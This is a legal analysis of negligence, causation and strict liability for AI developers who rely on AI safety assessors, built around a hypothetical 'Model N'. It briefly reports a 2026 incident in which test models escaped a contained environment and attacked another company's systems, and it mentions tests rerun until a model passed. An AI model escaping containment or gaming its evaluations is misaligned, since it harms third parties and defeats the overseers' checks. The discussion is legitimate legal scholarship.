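Courts have had the most experience with lawyers who rely on AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by Judge Castel in 2023, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it invented six judicial opinions. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Schwartz had looked for one of the cases and failed to find it, and the opposing side then said it could not find the cases either. At some point he asked ChatGPT whether the case he had looked for was real, and ChatGPT said it was. A developer that asks Model N to confirm Model N's own assessment would make much the same mistake.

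A second lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief after checking its style but none of the cases, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. An executive who approves a release after checking only that the paperwork is complete is in a similar position. Castel penalized both lawyers and their firm for bad faith, including conscious avoidance and false statements to the court. He said the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem early. His decision therefore does not establish that an honest failure to check an AI system is negligence.

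Later rulings come closer to that. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that judges called a lawyer's complete failure to check her citations reckless and did not require proof of bad faith. In a case described in Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*, only one lawyer had used ChatGPT and the others did not know, but the judge held that everyone who signed had a duty of reasonable inquiry that they could not delegate. A California appeals court held in July 2026 that lawyers must personally verify the authorities they cite, according to Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026).

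In *LNU v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, explained that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false brief, whatever tool produced the error. In a passage quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the court said it is not enough to confirm that the citations exist and are roughly on point, because a competent lawyer "must also read and reason."

These decisions make it unlikely that an American court would accept "the AI told us so" as a complete defense. They give less guidance on how much checking a developer must do, because lawyers have special duties to the court and looking up a case costs almost nothing. Checking a safety assessment can cost millions, and there may be no correct answer to check it against. The Hand formula allows for this difference, unlike a flat rule that the person who signs must verify everything.

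Malpractice law gives more protection to a doctor who relies on advice. Choi explains that courts usually judge doctors by customary care, meaning what doctors in the field do, and that following a recognized minority approach can be enough. A doctor who used a diagnostic system in the way the profession accepts would therefore have a strong defense even if the system was wrong. Courts have made exceptions, as in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), where the Supreme Court of Washington held two eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people that young. The test was inexpensive and harmless, and the disease could cause blindness.

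Juries in aviation cases have divided fault between the people who relied on a system and those who supplied it. In 1995, an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, entered the letter R into the flight computer, expecting it to select a nearby radio beacon called Rozo. The computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the plane turned off course and hit a mountain, killing 159 people. In 2000, a jury in Miami assigned 75% of the fault to the airline, 17% to the supplier of the navigation database and 8% to the maker of the computer. The developer in the Model N case could not share the blame with a supplier, because it both built the assessor and relied on it.

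A company also can't avoid the problem by treating its AI system as a separate party. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after traveling. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers also found that the customer had reasonably trusted the chatbot, since he had no reason to think one part of the website was less reliable than another. The decision has little formal authority because it came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. But the reasoning is sound, and it suggests that a court may excuse an outsider who trusted an AI system more readily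 than the company that ran it.

### Industry custom

Common practice may not excuse the developer, even if every leading AI company now relies on AI assessors and none would have paid for the human review. Judge Hand rejected a similar defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in 1928 when two of the barges sank in a gale. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains had missed a forecast that would have sent them to shelter. Only one tug company supplied its boats with receivers. Hand wrote that common practice usually shows what is prudent, but that an industry "never may set its own tests," because all of its members may have been too slow to adopt a new device.

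Hand found the tug case easier because the industry had no settled custom. Some tugs had radios and some did not, and he was willing to say that those with radios were right. By the same logic, if two or three leading developers paid for independent reviews before major releases, their practice would be strong evidence against a developer that did not. New York's highest court took a related view in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), which appears in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*. Ordinary glass in a bathtub enclosure had injured a tenant when shatterproof glass was becoming the standard. The court let jurors consider the changing custom but left them to decide whether that custom was reasonable.

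Choi thinks customary care, the standard used for doctors, may suit AI developers better than ordinary reasonable care. Practices are changing quickly, and a court that picked one approach too early might stop better ones from developing. Developers would also have to explain in court what their customs are, and courts could still punish obviously unacceptable conduct.

But medicine has many independent practitioners, while a handful of competing companies build the most advanced AI models. If all of them dropped the same check to save time, a customary care standard would let each defend itself by showing that the others had dropped it too. This seems a good reason to treat custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as the test for it.

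### The developer's own safety framework

A developer's published promises can also help set the standard. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The law covers certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, so it could apply to an accident on the scale of Model N's. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. State officials enforce these laws, and neither gives victims a separate right to sue.

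Victims can still use a violation as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that if a defendant has broken a statute meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat this as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. If the developer's framework promised an independent human review before every major release, the executive who skipped the review would have broken that promise and probably the statute. The developer could argue that the legislature wanted transparency and did not mean to create a standard for injury claims. Courts have not yet settled this question.

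Even if that answer succeeded, jurors would probably hear about the broken promise. American courts commonly admit a company's own safety rules as evidence of what the company thought prudent. They do not usually treat those rules as the legal standard, because that would punish companies for setting demanding rules. In the Model N case, the promise would make it hard to argue that the review was an odd or wasteful precaution.

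Following the framework would help the developer less than violating it would hurt. As van der Merwe and colleagues note, courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient, unless the legislature has provided otherwise. If a company wrote "our AI systems will assess each new model" and then did exactly that, jurors could still find the procedure too weak.

This gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. Ramakrishnan worries more generally that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. For example, a company that measures Model N's miss rate creates a document that claimants can later use against it. Courts could reduce this problem by treating failure to measure an assessor's miss rate as a serious fault in itself, so that a developer with no figure would be worse off than one with a mediocre figure.

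### Whether jurors can judge frontier practice

In the United States, a jury ordinarily decides whether a defendant took reasonable care. Many people in the AI industry would say that jurors can't sensibly judge methods that specialists still argue about. Choi takes a version of this concern seriously. He notes that decades of effort have failed to produce an agreed standard for reasonable software development, and that the US government acknowledges in its framework for managing AI risk that there is no consensus on how to measure that risk. He also sees some grounds for optimism, because there are few leading developers and they use quite similar methods.

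Many of the disputed questions are not very technical, which weakens the objection. Jurors don't need to understand neural networks to ask whether the company had measured how often Model N missed serious flaws, whether anyone had raised doubts, or why it had let the model assess its own successor. They can also look at what other developers did. In the tug case, four other captains had taken shelter that day, partly because of the weather forecast, and Hand remarked that courts seldom get such good evidence of what impartial experts think. If other companies had held back similar models for further checks, jurors could use that in the same way.

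Expert witnesses can explain the rest, although many people who know frontier AI well have worked for a developer or hope to. Judges can exclude unreliable experts. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that a court in Tacoma did so in August, after an expert's report cited academic articles that an AI system had invented.

Ramakrishnan suggests that claimants should be able to reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. If Model N's successor had broken into a hospital's computers, jurors could recognize that something had gone badly wrong without settling any debate about test methods. But they might also infer carelessness where there was none, since a careful developer can still release a model that misbehaves.

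Jurors are least reliable when the developer did a good deal of testing and the experts disagree about whether the risk was 0.3% or 1%. Those figures fall on either side of the break-even point, and perhaps nobody in the courtroom can tell which is closer to the truth. Jurors would also know that the accident had happened, which tends to make a risk look more obvious than it was. The burden of proof gives the developer some protection, because the claimants lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. To benefit from that protection, the Model N executive would need much better evidence than a single figure from Model N.

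## Proving that the reliance caused the harm

The victims can recover in negligence only if the developer's carelessness caused their injuries. The usual test is but-for causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the fault. As Ramakrishnan explains, the claimants must connect their injuries to whatever made the developer's conduct unreasonable. Showing that the new model caused the accident isn't enough. If the fault was skipping the human review, they must show that the review would probably have prevented their injuries.

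A proper assessment would have prevented the harm only if the reviewers had found the flaw and the developer had then acted on their findings. The 60% figure in the Model N case covers both steps. It might combine a 75% chance that the reviewers would have found the flaw with an 80% chance that the company would then have fixed the model or held it back. If the chance of the company acting were only 60%, the combined chance would fall to 45% and the claim would fail, even though each step on its own was more likely than not.

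This seems to reward a company for ignoring warnings, but English law limits the problem. Since *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a defendant can't escape liability by proving that it would have then committed a second breach of duty. A developer that learned of a serious flaw and released the model unchanged would often commit such a breach.

### A worthwhile review that would probably have failed

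If there is a 60% chance that the review would have succeeded, the claimants prove causation and recover the full $5 billion. The court does not deduct anything for the 40% chance that it would have failed.

Now suppose the review had only a 40% chance of preventing the accident. At the true risk of 2%, the $20 million review would still have reduced expected harm by $40 million. If the developer should have known the true risk, skipping the review was negligent. But the accident would probably have happened even with the review, so the victims get no compensation.

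| Chance the review would have prevented the accident | Expected loss averted | Was skipping it negligent? | Award under the but-for rule | Award under a loss-of-chance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| 40% | $40 million | Yes | Nothing | $2 billion |
| 60% | $60 million | Yes | $5 billion | $5 billion, or $3 billion if courts also discount above 50% |

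The same thing happens with any review with a chance of success between 20% and 50%. Many reviews of advanced AI may fall in that range, especially if Bowkis and colleagues are right that errors in AI-written assessments can remain after extensive human checking.

The claimants could try to overcome this problem by pointing to more than one missing check. Suppose two reviews were available, each costing $20 million and each with an independent 40% chance of preventing the accident. The first would avert $40 million in expected harm and the second another $24 million, so a reasonable developer would have bought both. Together, they would have had a 64% chance of preventing the accident, which is enough to prove causation. The argument is weaker if the reviews would have tended to miss the same flaws.

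Alternatively, the claimants could say that releasing the model was itself careless. Causation would then be easy to prove, because a model that nobody can use doesn't injure the public. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law allows this argument, and cites Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case, that if cricket can't be played on a ground without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. But the claimants would have to show that the release was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that a $20 million review was worth buying. The expected harm from release was $100 million, and the benefits of a leading AI model could easily exceed that. The claimants would have a better chance if a limited release would have preserved most of those benefits.

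### Paying for the lost chance

Courts have faced a similar problem in medicine, when a doctor carelessly misses a cancer and the patient dies, but would probably have died even with prompt treatment. Under a loss-of-chance rule, the doctor pays for the patient's lost chance of survival. Under the same rule, the victims in the 40% version of the Model N case would recover 40% of their loss, or $2 billion.

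The leading English decision on compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery is the House of Lords' *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). A doctor had dismissed a cancerous lump as harmless, which delayed treatment by nine months and cut the patient's chance of surviving ten years without the disease from 42% to 25%. The judges rejected his claim by three to two. Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought it irrational to compensate a patient who loses a 55% prospect of recovery but not one who loses a 45% prospect, since the doctor's duty to the second patient would be "hollow". Canadian courts also refuse to compensate lost chances in medical negligence cases. Acharya (2019) defends this position, arguing that such compensation would stop the law from treating litigants coherently.

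American courts are more receptive. According to Simons (2023), in *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, most courts that have considered whether to compensate a lost chance in medical cases award partial damages, although a significant minority award nothing. Simons does not consider whether the rule should extend beyond medicine. Victims of an AI accident would therefore be asking even a sympathetic court to apply it to a new kind of case.

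English law compensates some lost chances outside medicine, such as a client's chance of winning a lawsuit that a solicitor failed to start in time. Lord Hoffmann, in the *Gregg* majority, distinguished chances that depend on a human decision from those that depend on physical facts. Stevens (2005) questions this distinction. The Model N case doesn't fit neatly into either category, because whether reviewers would have spotted the flaw depends on people, but the victims' injuries are physical. An English court would probably follow *Gregg* and award nothing.

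Simons argues for partial damages mainly because, without them, defendants escape liability in a whole class of cases where they were plainly careless. This argument applies at least as well to AI developers, who might skip the same kind of review before every release.

Simons disagrees with most American courts about how to calculate the award. They subtract the risk the victim would have faced with proper care from the risk the victim actually faced. In the Model N case, the review would have cut the risk of an accident from 2% to 1.2%, a difference of 0.8 percentage points, so these courts would award 0.8% of $5 billion, or $40 million. Simons would divide the 0.8 points by the full 2%, which gives 40%, or $2 billion. His method makes more sense once the accident has happened, because the court no longer needs to allow for the chance that it won't happen. A court could also reach $2 billion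 by subtraction if it took the accident as given and said the victims had lost a 40% chance that someone would avert it.

A practical objection is that nobody may know whether the figure is 40%. In *Gregg*, the percentages came from the records of other patients with the same disease. No similar records exist for reviews of new AI models. A developer could plant flaws and count how many its reviewers found, but that would not show how often the developer would have acted on their findings. The but-for rule also needs an estimate, and under that rule a small error near 50% can change the award far more. Moving from 49% to 51% raises the award from nothing to $5 billion. If awards were proportional throughout, the same move would add $100 million.

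### When courts accept weaker proof

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that negligence claims against AI developers will often fail on causation. AI models are so opaque that claimants will struggle to connect a missing test with a later malfunction. He concludes that developers should face strict liability instead.

Ramakrishnan replies that American courts often relax the rules on causation when applying them strictly would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. If a company failed to warn of a danger, for example, courts may presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), holding that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962),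 a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. The court ordered full damages, although nobody could prove that a search would have saved him.

This approach could save many claims in which the evidence is unclear. It is harder to justify if good evidence puts the chance of success at 40%, because the evidence about causation then goes against the claimants. But a jury would rarely see such a precise figure. It would hear experts disagree, and clear proof that the developer had been careless would probably make it more willing to believe the claimants' expert.

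### Misuse and attacks by other people

The accident might also involve someone outside the company, such as a user who misuses the new model or an attacker who steals it. Lawyers call that person's act an intervening cause. It sometimes relieves the defendant of liability, but generally not if the risk of such an act is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

The result therefore depends on what Model N got wrong. Suppose it wrongly concluded that its successor could not help an amateur break into a power company's computers, and a criminal then used the successor to do so. The developer can't avoid liability by blaming the criminal, because the assessment was supposed to guard against such people. Suppose instead that a spy stole the model from the company's servers and used an ability that Model N had correctly described. The flaw in the assessment would not have caused the harm.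 The company might still be liable for poor security, much as the Florida Supreme Court held in 2008 that those who keep anthrax must guard against its theft. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear operators also remain liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate.

The victims of an attack must still show that the model made a difference. A skilled attacker might have succeeded without it or used a rival's model. The victims may be able to settle this from the developer's logs if customers use the model through the developer's servers. But if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, there may be no logs, and the victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan observes that this rewards developers for choosing the riskier form of release.

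### The evidence and who holds it

To prove causation, the claimants need to reconstruct how the company reached its decision and what it would have done with better information. The most useful records are these:

- The prompts that the company gave Model N, which might have left out the relevant danger or invited a favorable answer.
- The exact versions of Model N and its successor, so that experts can repeat the assessment.
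- Evaluation logs, including failed tests and tests that someone reran until the model passed.
- Drafts of the assessment, in case an early version gave a higher risk.
- Dissenting notes from staff, with a record of who received them.
- The approval record, meaning who signed, what they had read and what alternatives they considered. Approvals of earlier models would help to show how the company usually responded to bad news.

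The saved models are especially valuable because experts could use them to do the missing review after the accident. They would need to guard against hindsight, since reviewers who know a model is flawed will look harder. One solution is to give several teams a mix of flawed and sound models without saying which is which. If eight teams out of ten found the flaw, the claimants would have some direct evidence that a review would have caught it, though ten teams is a small sample. At $20 million a review, this would be expensive, but $5 billion is at stake. The claimants would still need other records, such as the approvals of earlier models, to show that the company would have acted on the finding.

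The developer holds nearly all of these records, and outside evaluators may have copies of what they received. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI could help claimants work out whose files to request. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's digital policy department (DG CNECT), explains that developers must allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about risks. They must also describe this allocation in their safety frameworks.

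In the United States, claimants get evidence mainly through discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. They can also subpoena outsiders, and judges can limit who sees trade secrets. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant records. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell jurors to presume that they were damaging. But a company may have deleted the logs months before anyone expected a lawsuit, and claimants usually can't obtain its confidential communications with its lawyers.

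VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect AI companies' files to contain an unusual amount of evidence that the companies foresaw the dangers, and note that AI will help claimants' lawyers search those files. They also expect the companies' lawyers to discourage such candor.

### Treating a malfunction as evidence of carelessness

If the records are missing or nobody can interpret them, courts could let jurors infer carelessness from what the model did. Product liability law's malfunction doctrine already allows an obvious malfunction to count as evidence of a defect. Ramakrishnan's proposal would bring a similar doctrine into negligence by letting some claimants reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A judge could go further and require the developer to prove that it was careful. Either version would help claimants who can't find an independent expert because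 many specialists depend on AI companies for access to models.

The doctrine would not remove the need to prove causation. In the 40% version of the Model N case, jurors might infer from the malfunction that the developer was careless, but the developer could still show that the missing review would probably have failed.

Another objection is that claimants who don't need to prove carelessness have less reason to investigate it, so the public may learn less about how the company made its decision. Ramakrishnan accepts that this is a real drawback but thinks it is unfair to make injured people pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others. He adds that claimants will still look for evidence of serious wrongdoing, because it can bring them punitive damages. For instance, plaintiffs in lawsuits over suicides allegedly encouraged by ChatGPT have accused OpenAI of rushing its safety tests.

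It can also be hard to say what counts as a malfunction. A model that breaks into a hospital's computers has clearly malfunctioned, but one that gives an engineer subtly bad advice may not have, even if the harm is just as great.

### Disclosure and presumptions in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), addresses missing proof more directly. It covers software that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026, and makes manufacturers liable for defects regardless of fault. Claimants must therefore link their injuries to the defect in the new model but don't have to prove that a review would have caught it. Claimants it covers could recover in full even in the 40% version, unless the developer had one of the directive's defenses.

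Once claimants present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is millions of log entries.

The court must presume that the model was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the model broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use. If the model was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimants show that it is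 likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the developer's liability to the victims, but the victims' own fault can.

Critics can fairly call "plausible" and "likely" vague. Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted* highlights both terms, which could allow people with speculative claims to obtain a company's files. A developer might also have to pay for harm that another model caused if it can't prove that its own model wasn't responsible. This second risk seems acceptable when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can check its logs, but more troubling when an outsider has downloaded and altered the model.

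The duty to disclose also covers only evidence the developer already has. The guide *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's draft law would let courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information. Finland's would not, and it also rules out fines for refusing to disclose. Some countries are late, including Austria, whose government had not put its bill before parliament by December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

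A company with embarrassing files might prefer to withhold them and accept the presumption of defect, especially if the defect is obvious. A court might also consider the dissenting notes and approval record irrelevant, since the claimants don't have to prove fault. The victims could then receive compensation without anyone learning why the company trusted Model N.

A separate AI liability directive would have set rules on disclosure and proof for fault-based claims, where those records matter most. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving it. For now, Europeans who want to prove that a developer was careless must rely on national rules of evidence.

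## Choosing between fault and strict liability

Many of these disputes over evidence would disappear under strict liability, which would make the developer pay no matter how careful it had been. The victims of the Model N accident would still have to show that the new model caused their injuries, but not that a reasonable company would have bought the $20 million review or that the review would have worked. The developer would owe $5 billion even if it had bought the review and the reviewers had missed the flaw.

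Under strict liability, the quality of Model N's assessment would not affect whether the developer was liable, only how well it managed its own risk. At the true risk of 2%, the company faces an expected bill of $100 million without the review and $40 million with it, so the review saves far more than it costs. At Model N's estimate of 0.1%, the review cuts the expected bill only from $5 million to $2 million, and an executive who believed the estimate would still skip it. Strict liability doesn't correct the mistaken belief, but it makes the company pay for the mistake, so the company has a reason to find out how often Model N is wrong.

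Strict liability also makes the developer pay for harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent. Under negligence, if the developer took reasonable care, the victims bear the $40 million expected loss that remains after the review. A strictly liable developer has to count that loss when deciding whether to release the model, and might release it later, to fewer people or not at all. Shavell (2024), an economist at Harvard Law School, argues that strict liability generally controls risk better than negligence.

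An American court could impose strict liability by treating the release as an abnormally dangerous activity or the new model as a defective product.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste, which stay dangerous even when everyone is careful. "Ultrahazardous" is the older word for "abnormally dangerous". The usual test comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, which lists six factors. Judges weigh them together, and no single factor decides the matter. They apply to the release of Model N's successor as follows:

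- The degree of risk. A 2% chance of a disaster within a year is high, but the victims would have to prove that the risk was anywhere near that. The developer would offer Model N's 0.1% in reply, so the assessment would still matter as evidence.
- The likely size of the harm. At $5 billion, with people injured, this clearly favors the victims.
- Whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk. The review would have cut the risk by 60% and left the rest, so both sides have something to say.
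- Whether the activity is common. Huge numbers of people use AI, but only a handful of companies release the most advanced models. The victims would say that releasing such a model is like blasting, which few people do even though many benefit from the tunnels.
- Whether the place is suitable. This made sense for explosives in a city but fits software badly. A court might ask instead whether the developer chose a needlessly risky setting, such as an unrestricted release.
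- Whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community. The developer would point to everything that people use its models for, and this is probably its best factor.

The newer *Restatement (Third)* drops suitability of place and community value as separate factors, which helps victims. Its test is whether the activity is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. But the rule, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, covers only physical harm. Porcaro admits this is an obstacle when the harm is financial loss or stolen data, though he thinks courts could stretch the doctrine.

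Courts have been reluctant to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical had leaked from a rail car near Chicago. The trial judge, as Sykes recounts, relied heavily on the six factors and held the shipper strictly liable. The appeals court reversed. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that carelessness had caused the leak and that negligence law could deal with carelessness. A note by the Illinois Courts lists this case alongside one in which the court refused to treat the manufacture of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, as abnormally dangerous. An AI developer could cite the PCB case to argue that it only made the model and that any dangerous activity was the user's.

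Under Posner's reasoning, the Model N victims have to argue in negligence that a proper review would probably have prevented the accident, and in strict liability that the release was dangerous even with proper care. American claimants can make both arguments in the same case, but each makes the other less convincing. The strict liability claim is strongest in the variant where no available check would have found the flaw, which is also where it is hardest to show that anyone was at fault.

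Shavell would drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. It exempts common activities however dangerous they are, including hunting, construction and natural gas transmission, and he thinks the first *Restatement* invented it. His criticism matters for AI because the requirement would protect developers more as dangerous systems became more common.

### Defective products

A business that sells a defective product is usually liable to the people it injures, but American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google. The lawsuit included claims of product liability as well as negligence, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether those claims should succeed.

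Product liability is also less strict than it sounds when the claim is about a product's design. Many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, and courts then compare costs and risks much as they do under the Hand formula. The victims might argue that the developer could have released the same model with fewer abilities. The developer would reply that removing those abilities would have made the model much less useful, and the two sides would then be arguing about what a reasonable company would have done, as in a negligence case.

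The product in the Model N case is the successor, because the developer supplied it to the public and it caused the injuries. Model N assessed the successor inside the company, as a pressure gauge might test bottles in a bottling plant. If a faulty gauge lets a weak bottle through and the bottle explodes, the injured customer sues over the bottle. American product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, and the bottler didn't sell the customer the gauge. Model N's faults could still help to prove negligence.

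The answer is less clear in Europe, where the European Union's Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The directive counts a company that makes a product for its own use as a manufacturer, and it covers products that a business puts into service without selling them. It also provides that a court judging a safety device should consider whether the device failed to do its job, as when a smoke alarm doesn't sound during a fire. A European claimant could therefore argue that an in-house assessor that missed a danger is itself a defective product.

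This argument has weaknesses. The directive excludes information, and a written assessment looks a lot like information. The directive also covers an unsold product only once it is first used in the European Union, so it would not cover an assessor that a company ran only in California. Even if the argument succeeds, it helps victims little when the same company made both models, because they can sue that company over the successor.

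The directive also leaves out many losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data. They can't claim for property used exclusively for work, data used for work, or purely financial losses. If $4 billion of the $5 billion was damage to factories and office computers, the directive would cover at most $1 billion. The businesses would have to rely on other national laws, which usually require proof of fault. The withdrawn AI liability directive would have made fault easier to prove.

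A model that reached the European market before December 9, 2026, stays under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But a model that changes substantially after that date, through an update or continued learning, counts as a new product. Developers update their models often, so many older models may soon come under the new rules.

The quality of safety checks still matters under one of the directive's defenses. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew. If a human review had even a 40% chance of finding the flaw, the developer would struggle to argue that it was undiscoverable. But if every possible check would have missed it, the developer may owe nothing, unless the country has removed this defense for that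 type of product. The table compares the rules, assuming that the victims can prove physical harm.

| Version of the Model N case | Negligence | Abnormally dangerous activity | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer carelessly skipped a review with a 60% chance of success | $5 billion | $5 billion | All covered losses |
| The developer carelessly skipped a review with a 40% chance of success | Nothing under the but-for rule | $5 billion | All covered losses |
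| The developer took reasonable care, but the review missed a discoverable flaw | Nothing | $5 billion | All covered losses |
| Nobody could have discovered the flaw | Probably nothing | $5 billion | Usually nothing |

### When another company supplied the assessor

If the developer had used another company's AI assessor instead of Model N, the victims would probably still sue the developer, which would then try to recover money from the supplier. Contribution lets a party that has paid more than its share recover part of the money from another party liable for the same harm. Indemnity shifts the whole loss, usually because a contract requires it.

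If a court assigned 30% of the fault to the supplier, the developer could seek $1.5 billion in contribution. But the developer could normally recover it only if the supplier were also liable to the victims, and the supplier would argue that it owed them nothing because it had only given the developer an opinion. The contract might also cap what the supplier owed the developer at, say, the $2 million annual fee, which would leave the developer with nearly the whole loss.

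Under the EU directive, the makers of a defective component and of the finished product are both liable to the victims, who can collect the full amount from either. A component has to be integrated into the product or connected to it. An AI monitor that runs alongside the released model could qualify, but an AI assessor that finished its work before the release probably doesn't. To sue the assessor's supplier under the directive, the victims would need the smoke alarm argument. The directive lets a small software company agree with a manufacturer that the manufacturer won't seek repayment from it, but the agreement can't limit what the company owes the victims.

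So a developer can't safely assume that buying an assessment transfers the risk. It has much the same reason to test a supplier's assessor as its own.

### The July 2026 incident

Both routes to strict liability would be hard to apply to the best-known accident involving AI agents so far. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that models it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. If OpenAI had not yet supplied those models to anyone, an American court would probably not treat them as products. It would also be hard to call the testing abnormally dangerous, because that doctrine is limited to physical harm and the reported harm was to computer systems and data. The EU directive gives companies like Hugging Face no claim. Such a victim would have to rely on negligence, where courts are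 wary of purely financial losses, or on computer-crime law.

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. As far as anyone has reported, nobody at OpenAI intended the models to enter Hugging Face's systems, and no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system does the hacking. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that a prosecutor could use a provision on recklessly causing damage. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking abilities, and had left one indirect link to the outside world.

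That theory has a gap, because the provision covers recklessly caused damage only when the person intentionally accessed the computer. Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld Robert Morris's conviction after his self-replicating program spread across university, government and military computers. But Morris released his program so that it would enter other people's computers, while OpenAI apparently thought it had contained the test. Victims can also sue under the act, but only over a violation of it, so they face the same problem.

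Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved any reduction in safeguards, what risk assessment they made and what containment they relied on. Such a record could be a good defense against a charge of recklessness. The defense would be weaker if an untested AI system had produced the assessment, since trusting it might itself have been reckless.

### American law and the bills in Congress

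Under California's Assembly Bill 316, which became law in October 2025, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil claim by saying that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly at fault (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

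AB 316 therefore doesn't create strict liability. Model N's developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the model's mistake, though it could not blame the AI itself. The developer could draw on Matthias's argument that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, but would have to support it with evidence about this particular flaw.

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, say existing liability law would work better. Eastland also finds few precedents on who must pay for harm caused by AI agents or how careful developers must be. For accidents like Model N's, existing law mostly means negligence, with its problems of proof.

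Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would change this, all of which were still only proposals in mid-October 2026.

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on September 30, 2025, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Although it is labeled a product liability bill, much of it bases liability on fault. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) notes that it makes developers liable for failing to exercise reasonable care, and Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes claims based on a reasonable alternative design.

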